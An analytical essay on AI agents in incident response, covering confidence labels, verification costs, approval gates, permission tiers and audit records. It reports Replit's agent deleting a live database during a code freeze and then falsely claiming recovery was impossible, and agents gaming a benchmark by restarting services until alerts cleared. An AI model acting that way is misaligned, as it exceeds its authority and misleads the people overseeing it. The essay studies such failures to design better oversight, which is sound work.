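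Even so, almost everyone opened some evidence. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources. They suggest that more people looked at evidence because the documents were in the same window, although fact-checking may also have felt more important than the tasks in the earlier studies. For incidents, this supports putting the query and its result beside the claim.

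The 36% is harder to apply. These participants weren't experts, and somebody had already chosen two short, relevant documents for them. They could also choose "do more research" without payments failing in the meantime. A responder knows the system much better but may have to find the relevant evidence in millions of log lines. Warren and colleagues caution that experts may use explanations differently and that people may find cherry-picked evidence harder to spot in longer documents.

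ARGUS reads live data through MCP servers and posts a diagnosis in Slack. The evidence on its use comes from only six on-call engineers, all at the company that developed it. All six used its diagnosis to form their first hypothesis and questioned its recommended fixes. One skipped their usual check of the servers and went straight to the AWS console because the report had named a missing file. This saved time because the report was right, but if it had been wrong, the engineer would have skipped a check that might have exposed the error.

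### What a confidence label measures

Some systems try to help the responder decide by labelling each diagnosis with a level of confidence. A numerical label is calibrated if it matches the share of diagnoses that turn out to be correct:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{label}=q)=q.$$

For example, about 80 of every 100 diagnoses labelled 80% should be correct.

PACE-LM, a 2023 method by Zhang and colleagues, was an early attempt to check AI diagnoses of cloud incidents. It used GPT-4 to judge whether the records of past incidents gave it enough information to assess the new one, and then to rate another model's proposed cause against those records. It combined the two scores into one confidence estimate. Scoring them separately is sensible because a cause can fit the available records well even if the records are too thin to support a judgement.

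Calibration alone doesn't make a label useful for deciding what to check. If every report from Meta's Diviner were labeled 45%, the labels would be perfectly calibrated for the scored cases, because that is how often Diviner identified the exact cause, but they wouldn't help a responder tell a good report from a bad one.

ARGUS now uses ordinary software to assign a confidence label, based on the share of tool calls that succeeded and how many of three other kinds of source (runbooks, similar past incidents and background files) contributed. The label isn't an estimate of probability. In an earlier version, the model generated the confidence rating itself, and the rating varied between runs of the same scenario.

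| Tool calls that succeeded | No other source | One other source | Two or three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Very low | Low | Low |
| Some, but under 60% | Low | Medium | Medium |
| 60% to under 100% | Medium | High | High |
| All | High | High | Very high |

Suppose an agent in the payment incident makes ten calls and finds a matching runbook and a similar past incident. Nine calls succeed, but the query that would show which programs hold the connections, and could decide between the hypotheses, times out. The label is still "high". If the agent had never tried that query, all its calls would have succeeded and the label would have been "very high". The rule therefore gives an agent a higher label for skipping a difficult check than for trying it and failing.

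The ten diagnoses in the ARGUS trial show the same weakness. Senja and colleagues injected a known fault for each one and report that ARGUS named the correct cause every time, but the final scoring marked two diagnoses as only partly correct. Under the rules above, both earn the label "very high", while the three that earn only "high" were all fully correct. Ten diagnoses are too few to show that worse diagnoses generally get higher labels, but they do show that a diagnosis with a high label still needs to be checked.

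Two of the engineers found the label useful, while three either ignored it under stress or thought it harmful. The sharpest criticism came from an engineer with experience of high-stakes operations, who feared that showing high confidence too early would "guide the team into the wrong direction." In the payment incident, a "very high" label beside the batch job could stop everyone from looking at the release.

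Senja and colleagues attribute the disagreement to two different questions. The label is supposed to describe the quality of the evidence, or whether the diagnosis is grounded, while the engineers who dismissed it wanted to know whether the diagnosis was correct. I'd add that the label doesn't quite measure the quality of the evidence either, because a successful call may be irrelevant, and a runbook that matches the alert's wording is not evidence about the current failure.

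Several of the engineers proposed that gaps in the evidence should be able to lower the label, but nothing should raise it above what the evidence supports. This would help with gaps the agent knows about. But in a real incident one of them described, ARGUS correctly reported that a server couldn't fetch the software image it needed, without showing that anything was missing from its report. An AWS clean-up policy had deleted the image, and ARGUS had no access to AWS. A line reading "Not checked: AWS" would have been more useful than any label.

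### What a check costs

A responder can compare the options by estimating how long each would take on average. Suppose they would need $S=40$ minutes to find the cause alone, and the agent's finding is right with probability $p=0.45$, the same as Diviner's exact-cause rate. A reliable check takes $c$ minutes. If the finding passes, the responder uses it. If it fails, they still have to solve the problem alone. The expected time is

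$$T_{\text{check}}=c+(1-p)S=c+22.$$

This is less than 40 minutes only if $c$ is under 18. With a 10-minute check, the expected time is 32 minutes.

The responder could also act on the finding immediately. If a wrong finding costs $L=30$ minutes before they start again from scratch, the expected time is

$$T_{\text{act}}=(1-p)(L+S)=0.55\times70=38.5\text{ minutes}.$$

Acting on the agent's finding unchecked is slightly better on average than ignoring the agent, so a reliable check is the best of the three options only if it takes less than 16.5 minutes. These averages include cases where the finding is wrong. In those cases, a responder who acts without checking needs 70 minutes, compared with 50 for one who first spends 10 minutes checking.

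All of this assumes that timing starts when the finding arrives, and that the repair takes the same time however the responder finds the cause. It also assumes that a wrong finding offers no useful clue, which is probably too pessimistic, since Diviner gives a useful direction more often than it finds the exact cause. Finally, it assumes that acting on a wrong finding wastes time but does no further damage, and that the check never passes a wrong finding or rejects a right one.

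The last assumption is the least realistic. If a check passes every right finding but catches only a fraction $d$ of the wrong ones, the expected time becomes

$$T=c+(1-p)\big[S+(1-d)L\big].$$

| What the responder does | Expected time |
|---|---|
| Solves the problem alone | 40 minutes |
| Acts on the finding unchecked | 38.5 minutes |
| Makes a 10-minute check that catches every wrong finding | 32 minutes |
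| Makes a 10-minute check that catches half of them | 40.3 minutes |
| Makes a 1-minute check that catches a fifth of them | 36.2 minutes |

A slow, unreliable check is worse than no check. A 10-minute check has to catch at least 61% of wrong findings to be better than acting without one. Rerunning the query takes one minute and needs to catch only about 6%, so it is nearly always worth doing, even though it misses most errors of interpretation.

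Suppose a responder makes mistakes at the same rates as participants in the fact-checking experiment, rejecting 27% of right findings and accepting 36% of wrong ones. These rates count "do more research" as a rejection. Even with a five-minute check, the expected time is about 38 minutes, which is hardly better than acting unchecked. An experienced responder with one well-chosen query should do better, but may still miss some mistakes.

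With two responders, one can run the 10-minute check while the other investigates the problem without using anything from the agent. If the check is reliable, they finish in 10 minutes when the finding is right and 40 when it is wrong, or 26.5 minutes on average. This takes a second person's time, but it also gives the team a blind investigation.

The time available for checking also depends on the fault. The engineers in the ARGUS study estimated that the tool saved 20 to 30 minutes on unfamiliar faults but only two to five on routine ones. If a responder can solve a routine fault alone in 10 minutes, a check has to take less than 4.5 minutes to be better than working alone. Unfamiliar faults leave more time for checking, but the responder is less likely to know what to check.

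Splunk's survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries, published in October 2026, suggests that many teams don't have the numbers they would need for this calculation. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, 62% frequently rely on agents to work out why a system failed, and over half can't measure whether the agents are right. Splunk sells tools for monitoring AI agents, so it has an interest in finding that customers need them.

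The figure behind "over half" appears to measure something slightly different. IT-Online's *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (2026) reports that 56% can't measure "AI workload metrics like LLM response quality". Response quality is broader than diagnostic accuracy, but a team that can't measure the quality of its agents' answers is unlikely to know its own value of $p$.

Most respondents think agents have made them faster, and 86% say they detect problems sooner, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*. But 14% told Splunk that recovery had become slower, and Infosecurity Magazine lists the extra time spent double-checking agents, which Splunk calls a "verification tax", among the main complaints. The calculation above shows how the extra checking could outweigh the benefit, but the survey can't show how often it does.

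People can also misjudge their own speed. Morey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by the research nonprofit METR in which software developers with AI tools took 19% longer but believed they had finished 20% faster. Those tools are old now, but the study is still a reason to prefer measured recovery times to survey answers.

### Keeping people able to investigate

The 40-minute figure in the calculation holds only if the responder can still solve the problem alone. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an article about people who supervise automated industrial processes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people may lose this ability. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to take over when something unusual happens. The operator therefore gets less practice but needs more skill, because the remaining cases are the difficult ones. Bainbridge warned that a formerly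 experienced operator who has only been monitoring for some time may in effect be inexperienced.

Kalache (2026) raises the concern for engineers whose incidents go to AI agents. Suppose the payment company's agent correctly handles every simple connection shortage for a year. A new engineer approves its repairs but never has to find out which program holds the connections. When the release goes out with the wrong account, the engineer may not think to list the connections by network address. If solving the problem alone takes that engineer 80 minutes instead of 40, the agent looks more valuable in the calculation, even though the team has become worse at noticing the agent's mistakes.

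Agents also free up time, and a team can spend some of it on drills. An engineer may learn very little from a routine 3 a.m. page after the tenth time, whereas a drill can cover a rare failure during working hours, with a colleague there to explain it. Engineers can also learn from an agent's reports. In the ARGUS study, an engineer who had joined three months earlier said that a report on an unfamiliar messaging system had provided enough background to understand the fault and choose the next step.

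This reply works only if the team actually holds the drills, and spare time tends to go to other work. Bainbridge also recommended simulator practice, but she pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. A team can partly avoid this problem by having engineers investigate some real, low-impact incidents before they open the agent's report. The team would then see how long people take on their own.

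Drills can also test how well responders check reports. The organisers could replay an old incident with a plausible but wrong report, such as the 440 connections under the batch job's account, and record how many responders notice the error and how long it takes. They would need to mix in correct reports, because people who expect a trick will check more carefully than they normally do. After enough drills, the team would have its own estimates of $c$ and $d$.

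## Which repairs should wait for approval

A check protects the service only if the repair can't run until the check is finished. In the payment incident, the responder may still be waiting for a query to finish when an agent with write access rolls back the release. A gate, enforced outside the agent, prevents this by blocking the repair until a condition is met. The condition is often a person's approval, but it can also be something ordinary software can test, such as whether a recent backup exists.

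### Gates, instructions, notifications and reviews

If the payment team writes "never roll back without asking" in the agent's prompt, that is an instruction, which the model may not follow. The team has a gate if the agent has no credentials for changing the release and a separate program runs the rollback only after the responder approves it. A "rolling back now" message is a notification, which helps only if someone sees it in time to intervene. A review the next morning is too late to stop the rollback, though it may prevent a second mistake.

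Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, ran into this difference in July 2025 while testing Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database holding data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. SFist (2025) adds that the agent had directions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing." The deletion went through, so evidently nothing outside the agent enforced the freeze or the directions.

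In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent then told him a rollback was impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback feature that explicitly covers database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent. Responders should likewise challenge any agent's statement about whether a change is reversible, both before approving the change and before giving up on recovering from it.

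Press reports also repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked" when queries came back empty. The model wrote that text after Lemkin questioned it, so it is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did confirm the deletion, and he announced an automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation matters most, because it puts the live database out of the agent's reach whatever the prompt contains.

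Lemkin was building software, not responding to an incident, but repair work carries similar risks. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) cites a study by Al Hasan and Biswas that confirmed 547 safety failures by coding agents among 16,586 reported issues. Of those failures, 326 were of high or critical severity, and over 65% happened while the agent was fixing a bug or setting something up.

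### One rollback through a gate

At the SREcon conference, Papapanagiotou proposed that any change by an agent should require a dry-run preview, a reason, a link to the ticket and a person's confirmation. This covers everything up to the approval, but a good deal can still go wrong afterwards. Suppose the payment service runs on Kubernetes, the servers with the new release form their own group, and the agent proposes its rollback at 14:10. A full gate would work like this:

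1. The agent submits the exact command, `kubectl rollout undo deployment/payments-new --to-revision=41`, instead of a sentence such as "roll back the release". An approval covers this command and no other.
2. The gate makes a dry run, which previews the change without applying it. The preview shows the old version replacing the new one on a fifth of the servers. It would expose a wrong target, but it can't predict whether payments will recover.
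3. The agent attaches its reason, its evidence and the ticket. Its only evidence is the timing, and the request also has to show that the query about database connections timed out.
4. The gate asks a named person who is responsible for the payment service. This responder doesn't approve yet. They list the connections by network address and find that 440 of the 500 come from servers running the new release. They save the list, because restarting those servers will erase it, and approve the command at 14:14.
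5. Just before running the command, the gate checks that the system still matches the preview. If a colleague has extended the release to half the servers or deployed a fix, the approval lapses and the agent must submit a new request.
6. The gate runs the command with credentials that the agent never receives, so the agent can't substitute a different command.
7. Software tests the effect. The failure rate should return to 0.2% and the number of connections should stay low. The restart frees connections, so an early recovery proves little. The pool took about three minutes to fill the first time, so the test should last at least ten, with the batch job still running.
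8. If failures get worse, the gate runs an undo command that the responder approved along with the rollback. Here it would reinstall the new release, but it can't recover payments that failed in the meantime.

The undo needs testing in advance. If the new release had changed the format of the stored payments, for example, the old version might not be able to read them, and the dry run would not reveal this.

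### When a gate is worth its delay

The gate in this example held back a correct repair for four minutes while payments were failing. Whether that is a good trade depends on five quantities. Let $p$ be the chance that the repair is right, $H$ the harm if it is wrong, and $q$ the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong one. Let $w$ be the approval delay in minutes and $c$ the cost of each minute of outage (in the earlier calculation about checking, $c$ was the length of the check). The gate pays when

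$$q(1-p)H > p\cdot c\cdot w.$$

The left side is the expected harm that the gate prevents, and the right side is the expected harm from delaying a repair that would have worked. If $c=1$, harm is measured in minutes of the current outage.

With $p=0.9$ and $w=5$, the delay costs 4.5. Suppose a mistaken restart does 2 units of harm and a mistaken database deletion does 600.

| Repair | Chance the reviewer catches a mistake | Harm prevented | Cost of delay | Does the gate pay? |
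|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 100% | 0.2 | 4.5 | No, let it run |
| Database deletion | 100% | 60 | 4.5 | Yes, make it wait |
| Database deletion | 5% | 3 | 4.5 | No |

In the last row, the expected harm is 60 for an unguarded deletion and 61.5 with the weak gate, including 4.5 for the delay. This doesn't mean the agent should delete databases without asking, because the formula leaves out the option of not giving it this power at all. If a responder would then need 20 extra minutes to solve the problem some other way, the harm would be only 20. Gated deletion becomes better than withholding the power once the reviewer catches about three quarters of mistakes, so the team should either improve the review that much or withhold the power.

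The rule also applies to the rollback in the payment incident. At 14:10 the timing fits the release and the batch job equally well, so $p$ is about 0.5. Suppose a mistaken rollback would waste 10 minutes, and a four-minute review catches 90% of mistakes. On average, the review would save 4.5 minutes and lose 2, so the rollback should wait. By 14:14 the responder knows where the connections come from, and $p$ may be 0.95. A second four-minute review, perhaps by a manager, would save 0.45 minutes on average and lose 3.8, so the rollback should run without it.

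These numbers are rough, and the rule assumes that the reviewer never rejects a correct repair. It also assumes that every minute of delay does the same harm, which isn't true when a disk will be full in three minutes.

### How often agents are right and reviewers notice

A value of 0.9 for $p$ is generous. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 failures to diagnose and repair in live test systems. The repair worked in 40% to 79% of runs, depending on the agent, the model and whether the testers added unrelated minor faults. Even after a correct diagnosis, it worked in only 68% to 89%. A failed repair often leaves the system as it was, so these rates don't measure how often agents cause damage.

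With $p=0.75$, the deletion's gate would be worth having even if the reviewer caught only 5% of mistakes, since it would prevent 7.5 units of harm and cause 3.75. But it would still be far from good enough, because the mistakes the reviewer missed would cause an expected harm of 142.5 units.

Agents also repaired 22% to 62% of the failures they had misdiagnosed, often by trying again. Stratus, an agent built to repair cloud services, averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the added faults. If each attempt needed a five-minute approval, approvals would take an average of 19 minutes after a wrong diagnosis, twice as long as after a right one, and the reviewer may read the later requests less carefully.

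The best evidence about reviewers comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for approval before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably for safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness.

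In a more revealing test, Anthropic's testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to the website Hyrax. They caught roughly 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier caught 89% of the same commands throughout. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most manual approvals with the classifier, and approving code is not the same as approving a repair during an outage. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% is worrying. By the rule above, a five-minute gate on the database deletion prevents 10.2 units of harm at the 17% rate but only 3 at the 5% rate, so it is worthwhile at the start of the session but not after the fiftieth request.

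Teams can respond by requesting approval less often. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans. This suggests that they read a plan more carefully than a single command, though some may reject a safe plan because they want something else. For an incident, the finding favours requesting approval once for a complete repair, including the steps to test and undo it, over requesting it for each command.

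An automatic check can also make a gate worthwhile for small repairs. If a classifier catches 89% of mistakes and takes six seconds, it prevents 0.18 units of harm on the restart, while the delay adds 0.09. For the deletion, the 11% of mistakes it misses would still leave 6.6 units of expected harm, so a person should review it too.

### Permission tiers

Most teams can't estimate five quantities during a night-time incident, so they sort repairs into tiers beforehand. The agent may run some repairs by itself, must ask before running others, and has no access to the rest. LeadDev's *Your AI agent just blamed the network team. Now what?* (2026) gives the examples of restarting a non-critical service during a quiet night, which may be safe to automate, and changing a live network's firewall, which should always need a person's approval, however confident the agent is.

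The decision rule supports such a fixed line. If a mistake does 600 units of harm and the reviewer catches every mistake, a five-minute wait for approval is worthwhile unless the repair is right more than 99.2% of the time. Few teams could have enough evidence to claim that success rate.

LeadDev also recommends moving an agent up through the tiers slowly. It first investigates real incidents for at least 30 days while only an evaluation team sees the results. Responders then see its findings, but it still can't change anything. It can make a few kinds of repair only after many accurate investigations, and each kind needs the consent of the team that owns the affected system. Its credentials should cover one investigation and expire afterwards.

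Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has separate settings for what the agent can access and whether it needs approval to act. The Reader level lets the agent only observe, while the Privileged level also lets it make changes. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, an agent in Review mode proposes an action and waits for approval, while in Autonomous mode it acts immediately and reports afterwards. The system enforces approval for operations on Azure infrastructure, so a team should check how the product handles any other actions its agent can take.

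Microsoft suggests Review mode for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous mode for incidents in staging, a test copy of the service. It advises teams to start in Review mode for two to four weeks and then switch the patterns they "consistently approve" to Autonomous. This is a poor test if people approve nearly everything, because approvals given without scrutiny would then be the reason for removing review. A better test is how often the repairs worked and kept working, and whether reviewers rejected a few deliberately planted bad proposals.

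A Reader agent can still make changes, because Microsoft lets an administrator authorise it to act temporarily with the administrator's own access. According to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, only administrators can approve actions in Review mode, and the audit shows who approved each action and which identity the agent used. But administrators often have much broader permissions than a single repair needs, and Amazon blamed overly broad permissions for its disputed outage of December 2025.

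A repair can also be in the wrong tier, because the harm it does depends on the incident. LeadDev lists adding capacity, which is usually harmless, among the repairs an agent might make by itself. In the payment incident, though, every new server running the faulty release would compete for the same 500 connections. An agent that mistook the failures for a surge in demand could add servers and make the failures worse, even though the team had classed that repair as safe.

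### Checking a plan against written policy

Written rules can be more specific than tiers, and software can apply them before anyone acts. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses et al., 2026) tested this on 200 closed security incidents from one financial-sector organisation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each incident's records and drafted a response plan from a list of five actions, such as collecting forensic evidence, isolating a machine or restoring it. The models could only propose actions. For each incident, each model drafted one plan with the policy in its prompt and one without it, for 800 plans in all.

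The checker is ordinary software and uses three kinds of rule. One kind requires an action, such as isolating a machine when an attacker appears to control it remotely. Another sets the order of actions, so that responders collect evidence before they restore a machine. The third requires approval for restoring or isolating a machine. If a plan contains only "restore the machine", the checker adds evidence collection and removes the restoration unless the record shows an approval.

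| Model | Plans that broke a rule, no policy in the prompt | Plans that broke a rule, policy in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

The same policy text made GPT-5.2 slightly more compliant and Claude much less so, and Barbieri and colleagues don't establish why. The result held when they repeated the experiment three times. A team that relies on the prompt to enforce its approval rules could therefore make its agent less compliant. Across all 800 plans, the checker removed 466 unapproved actions, 431 of them restorations.

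The 87% is less serious than it sounds, because the models were drafting plans for an analyst to review and approve, not restoring machines without permission. The comparison with human analysts, who broke no rules, is also weak, because the study inferred their approvals from the type of task rather than from approval logs.

Barbieri and colleagues also found that the checker never removed an action the analysts had taken in the same incident. For restorations this was inevitable, since the analysts' records contained none, so the study can't show whether any of the 431 restorations would have helped. Deleting a good rollback from the plan during an outage would be harmful, so the checker's alternative setting, which passes such actions to a person, is closer to what a responder needs. The main test also covered only the approval rules, because no plan triggered the other two kinds of rule.

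Those other kinds could still be useful. The payment team could write a rule that the agent must save the list of database connections before it restarts any payment server, and the checker would insert that step whenever an agent left it out. But the checker would also pass a rollback aimed at the wrong cause, as long as the plan followed every rule.

### Undoing repairs that make things worse

A team can also let the agent try a repair and undo it if the system gets worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built the Stratus agent around this idea, which they call transactional no-regression. They first define the severity of a system's state $s$ as

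$$\mu(s)=w_1|A|+w_2|V|+w_3|L|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of active alerts, $|V|$ the number of broken service commitments and $|L|$ the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, and a complete crash has infinite severity. Before each repair, the software saves the current state, $s_{\text{pre}}$. The agent then runs up to 20 commands, which lead to a new state, $s_{\text{post}}$. The software keeps the repair only if

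$$\mu(s_{\text{post}})\le\mu(s_{\text{pre}}),$$

and otherwise restores the saved state.

For example, moving work off a faulty machine may raise the severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9. The software keeps this repair because the severity ends lower than it started. Installing a bad version may raise the severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, so the software undoes the installation, which brings the severity back to 15. Since each repair ends at or below its starting severity, no sequence of repairs can end above the original level.

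This guarantee depends on the undo restoring the saved state exactly and on only one agent changing the system at a time. Stratus therefore refuses any action it can't undo, or replaces it with a reversible one. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not recognise every destructive command.

Using GPT-4o, an old model, Stratus solved nine of 13 repair problems when it undid each failed attempt before retrying. It solved three when it retried without undoing the failed attempt, and two when it had only a single attempt. Thirteen problems are very few, but the difference is large, and a plausible explanation is that a failed repair often leaves the system harder to fix. In newer tests by Clark and colleagues, some of whom also built Stratus, it had the highest repair rate of any agent they tried, 78.5% with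 Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate fell to 61.1% when they added unrelated minor faults.

The guarantee covers less than it seems to in a live service. Customers experience the severity of 30 even if the software later returns it to 15, and an undo can't recall an email or reverse a payment that has already gone out. Stratus can keep its own agents from making changes at the same time, but engineers also make changes during an incident. If the responder pauses the batch job while the agent is restarting servers, the agent may get credit for the responder's repair, or its undo may overwrite the responder's change.

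The severity measure can also miss a fault that comes back. Restarting the payment servers would free their connections and clear the alerts for about three minutes, so the restart would pass a test after one minute and be kept. Clark and colleagues found the same flaw in ITBench, an older benchmark, where an agent could "solve" 8 of the 18 repair problems by restarting software until the alert cleared, without fixing the fault.

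Even so, approval matters most for repairs that nobody can undo. A reliable undo lowers $H$ in the decision rule, which may fall from 600 to only the few minutes it takes to notice and reverse a mistake.

### The dispute over write access

Salter (2026), in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, quotes Beth Adele Long of the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs, who wants agents to have only read access during incidents. She considered an exception for trivial repairs but decided against it, because write access "powerful enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous." She says incidents are confusing enough without responders having to undo a bizarre decision that an agent carried out at AI speed.

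Long also cites the finding that bad AI predictions hurt people's performance much more than good ones help. This supports caution about agents in general, but it doesn't favour read-only access in particular, because a responder can also follow bad advice from a read-only agent. She gives no figures on incidents in which agents had write access.

Krafton also limits its agents to assistance, because a mistaken repair can be hard to undo, though its engineer Junghun Kim would like autonomous agents "someday", TechTarget reports. Krafton had 107 incidents in 2024 and 24 in 2026 up to early June, a pace of about 55 a year. The average time to detect one fell from 8.8 minutes to 1.6. Kim doesn't credit AI for these gains, so they show how much a team can improve without autonomous agents. Average repair time is also down to about ten minutes, which leaves little time for an agent to save.

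Salesforce has a stronger case for automating repairs because it has to make so many at once. Donoghue's *How Agentforce Empowered Incident Response Automation to Cut Common Resolution Time* describes engineers woken at 3 a.m. who had to check 10 to 15 tools and then start thousands of repair jobs by hand. Agents now rank the affected customers and prepare the jobs in order, and a person can start a repair with one click. Donoghue, who runs incident response at Salesforce, reports that this cut response time by 70% to 80% for the most common major incidents, some of which used to last more than 12 hours.

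The figure comes from the company that sells the agents, and it combines the effects of ranking customers and running repairs. It is also weak evidence against approval gates. A five-minute review would take less than 1% of a 12-hour incident, so Salesforce probably saved most of its time by automating the steps before and after approval. Reviewers could easily start approving repairs out of habit, as users do in Claude Code.

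The makers of autonomous agents go further. Chen and colleagues argue that engineers who must approve every step can't keep up with the number of failures in large cloud systems. Microsoft advertises that its agent can run any Azure command and, for the same symptom, can choose a restart in one case and extra capacity in another. That flexibility is useful when a fixed script would fail, but it makes the agent's repairs harder to judge in advance. A team can't measure how often a repair works when the agent has just devised it, as it can for a particular restart.

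Long's claim that useful write access is usually dangerous seems too strong for some repairs. Restarting one of many identical servers can end an incident, and doing so by mistake does very little harm. But teams can easily misjudge which repairs are harmless, as in the example of adding servers to a system with no free database connections. Long's rule avoids the need to make that judgement during an outage.

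Her rule also slows a team down less than it may seem to, because agents mostly read. Reads make up 96.9% of tool calls in Amazon's Kiro system, and Clark and colleagues found that 60% to 72% of calls were read-only commands even when agents had to carry out the repair. A team with a read-only agent keeps nearly all of the investigation and loses some time at the end, when a person has to run the command. That might take a minute for the payment rollback, but it could take hours for Salesforce's thousands of repair jobs, which is a good reason to let software run those jobs once a person has approved the plan.

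## What an audit must preserve and who is accountable

Suppose the responder in the payment incident approves the rollback at 14:14 and payments recover at 14:17. The next morning, the head of payments asks why payments failed for twelve minutes, and whether the responder was right to delay the rollback for four of them. The team can answer only if it kept a record of what the responder knew at the time, and someone has to be responsible for answering.

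### Logging, auditability and accountability

An audit requires reconstructing the incident, and a team can have plenty of automatically recorded logs and still be unable to do that. If the deployment log shows the rollback and the chat has a message reading "approved", but the agent's query results are gone, an auditor can tell that someone agreed to the rollback but not what they based that decision on.

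Accountability also requires someone who can ask questions. In "Analysing and Assessing Accountability" (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, a company with an auditable system and a perfect record isn't accountable to anyone if it lets nobody question it.

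Different reviewers need different things from an audit record. Colleagues at a postmortem want the raw queries, while a court wants proof that nobody has changed them. After a billing incident, a customer mostly wants to know whether the company charged them twice.

A language model can't be the actor in Bovens's sense. It can write an explanation on request, but it has no duty to write a true one and faces no consequences if the forum rejects it. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told its user that a rollback was impossible. An auditor should check an agent's later explanation against the record, and put the questions to a person or a company.

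In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) explain how to keep records that such a forum can use. They focus on automated decisions about people and organisations, such as loan approvals, but say the approach could extend to other algorithmic systems. They borrow it from English administrative law, where courts mostly review whether an official followed a proper process, not whether the outcome was right. Reviewing the process also suits a responder, who may follow a sound one and still approve the wrong repair.

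### The contents of an audit record

| What to keep | Question it answers | Example from the payment incident |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, prompt, standing instructions and stored lessons | What was the agent working from? | The workflow in force that day had no step for listing database connections |
| Tool calls, with query, time range and status | What did the agent check, and which checks failed? | The query for connections by program timed out |
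| Results as they appeared at the time | What could the agent and the responder have known? | 500 of 500 connections were in use |
| Rejected hypotheses, with reasons | What else did the agent consider? | It dropped the connection shortage for lack of evidence |
| Identities and roles | Who or what made each call? | The responder, not the agent, listed the network addresses |
| Approvals and refusals, with the request as displayed | What did the approver agree to, and what did they see? | The request arrived at 14:10, and the responder approved the exact command at 14:14 |
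| Actions and their measured effects | What changed, and did it help? | The failure rate returned to 0.2% at 14:17 |
| Permissions and rules set before the incident | Who allowed the agent to do this? | The service owner had put rollbacks in the tier that needs approval |

Teams are most likely to forget the last row. Cobbe and colleagues call this "unwitting opacity": people fail to record organisational decisions because they don't realise an investigator will need them. They also advise recording what actually happens, since daily practice often departs from the written procedure. For example, a written rule that responders must read the evidence before approving a repair doesn't show that they read it.

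The record has to contain the agent's outputs because an auditor may not be able to reproduce them. Vendors retire old models, and even the same model can answer the same prompt differently. The documents the agent read can change too. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes trouble on Amazon's retail website in March 2026 to "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent took from an old wiki. If someone corrects such a page after the outage, an auditor who looks it up may wrongly conclude that the agent invented the bad advice.

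JustDiag, the diagnosis system from Peking University, keeps rejected hypotheses, marks each one's status and adds an audit event in every round of its investigation. But it also removes duplicated or broken links from its graph as it works, as Bi and colleagues explain. This makes the graph easier to read during the incident. For an audit, the team would want to log the removed links separately, because one of them may have influenced the agent before it was removed.

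### Expiring telemetry and hindsight

Monitoring systems discard detail to save space. Amazon's CloudWatch, for example, keeps one-minute metrics for 15 days, five-minute metrics until day 63, and only hourly metrics after that. In the payment incident, payments failed at 9% for 12 minutes and at 0.2% for the rest of the hour. The hourly average is about 2%, which looks like a mild fault lasting the whole hour. An auditor who arrives after three months cannot see that the failures began three minutes after the release.

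Some evidence disappears much sooner. The list of open database connections existed only until the servers restarted, so the responder had to save it before then. Keeping all telemetry at full detail would be very expensive, but the agent and the responder read only a tiny fraction of it. Software can copy the results they read into the audit record as each query finishes.

Even when reviewers have all the evidence, they still know how the incident ended. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested the effect of such knowledge in 1975. He gave people an account of a historical episode, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them how it had supposedly ended. Those who were told an ending rated it as more likely than the others did, even when it was false.

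At 14:10 in the payment incident, the timing fitted the batch job as well as it fitted the release. A review could similarly overlook this and call the release the obvious suspect and the four-minute wait a mistake. The team can reduce this bias by building the timeline from the record before anyone discusses the cause, and by labeling anything it learned later as such.

People also edit reviews. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that an internal Amazon document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before the meeting about the document. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI tools, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. The deletion may have corrected an error or removed an embarrassing fact. A version history with a reason for each change would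 help a reader tell which.

### Making changes to the record visible

A common way to expose later changes is to chain the entries together. For each entry $e_i$, software calculates a fingerprint

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,e_i),$$

where $H$ is a function that turns any text into a short code, and $\|$ joins the previous fingerprint to the new entry. If someone changes the approval time in entry 40 from 14:14 to 14:11, fingerprint 40 no longer matches, and neither do the later ones.

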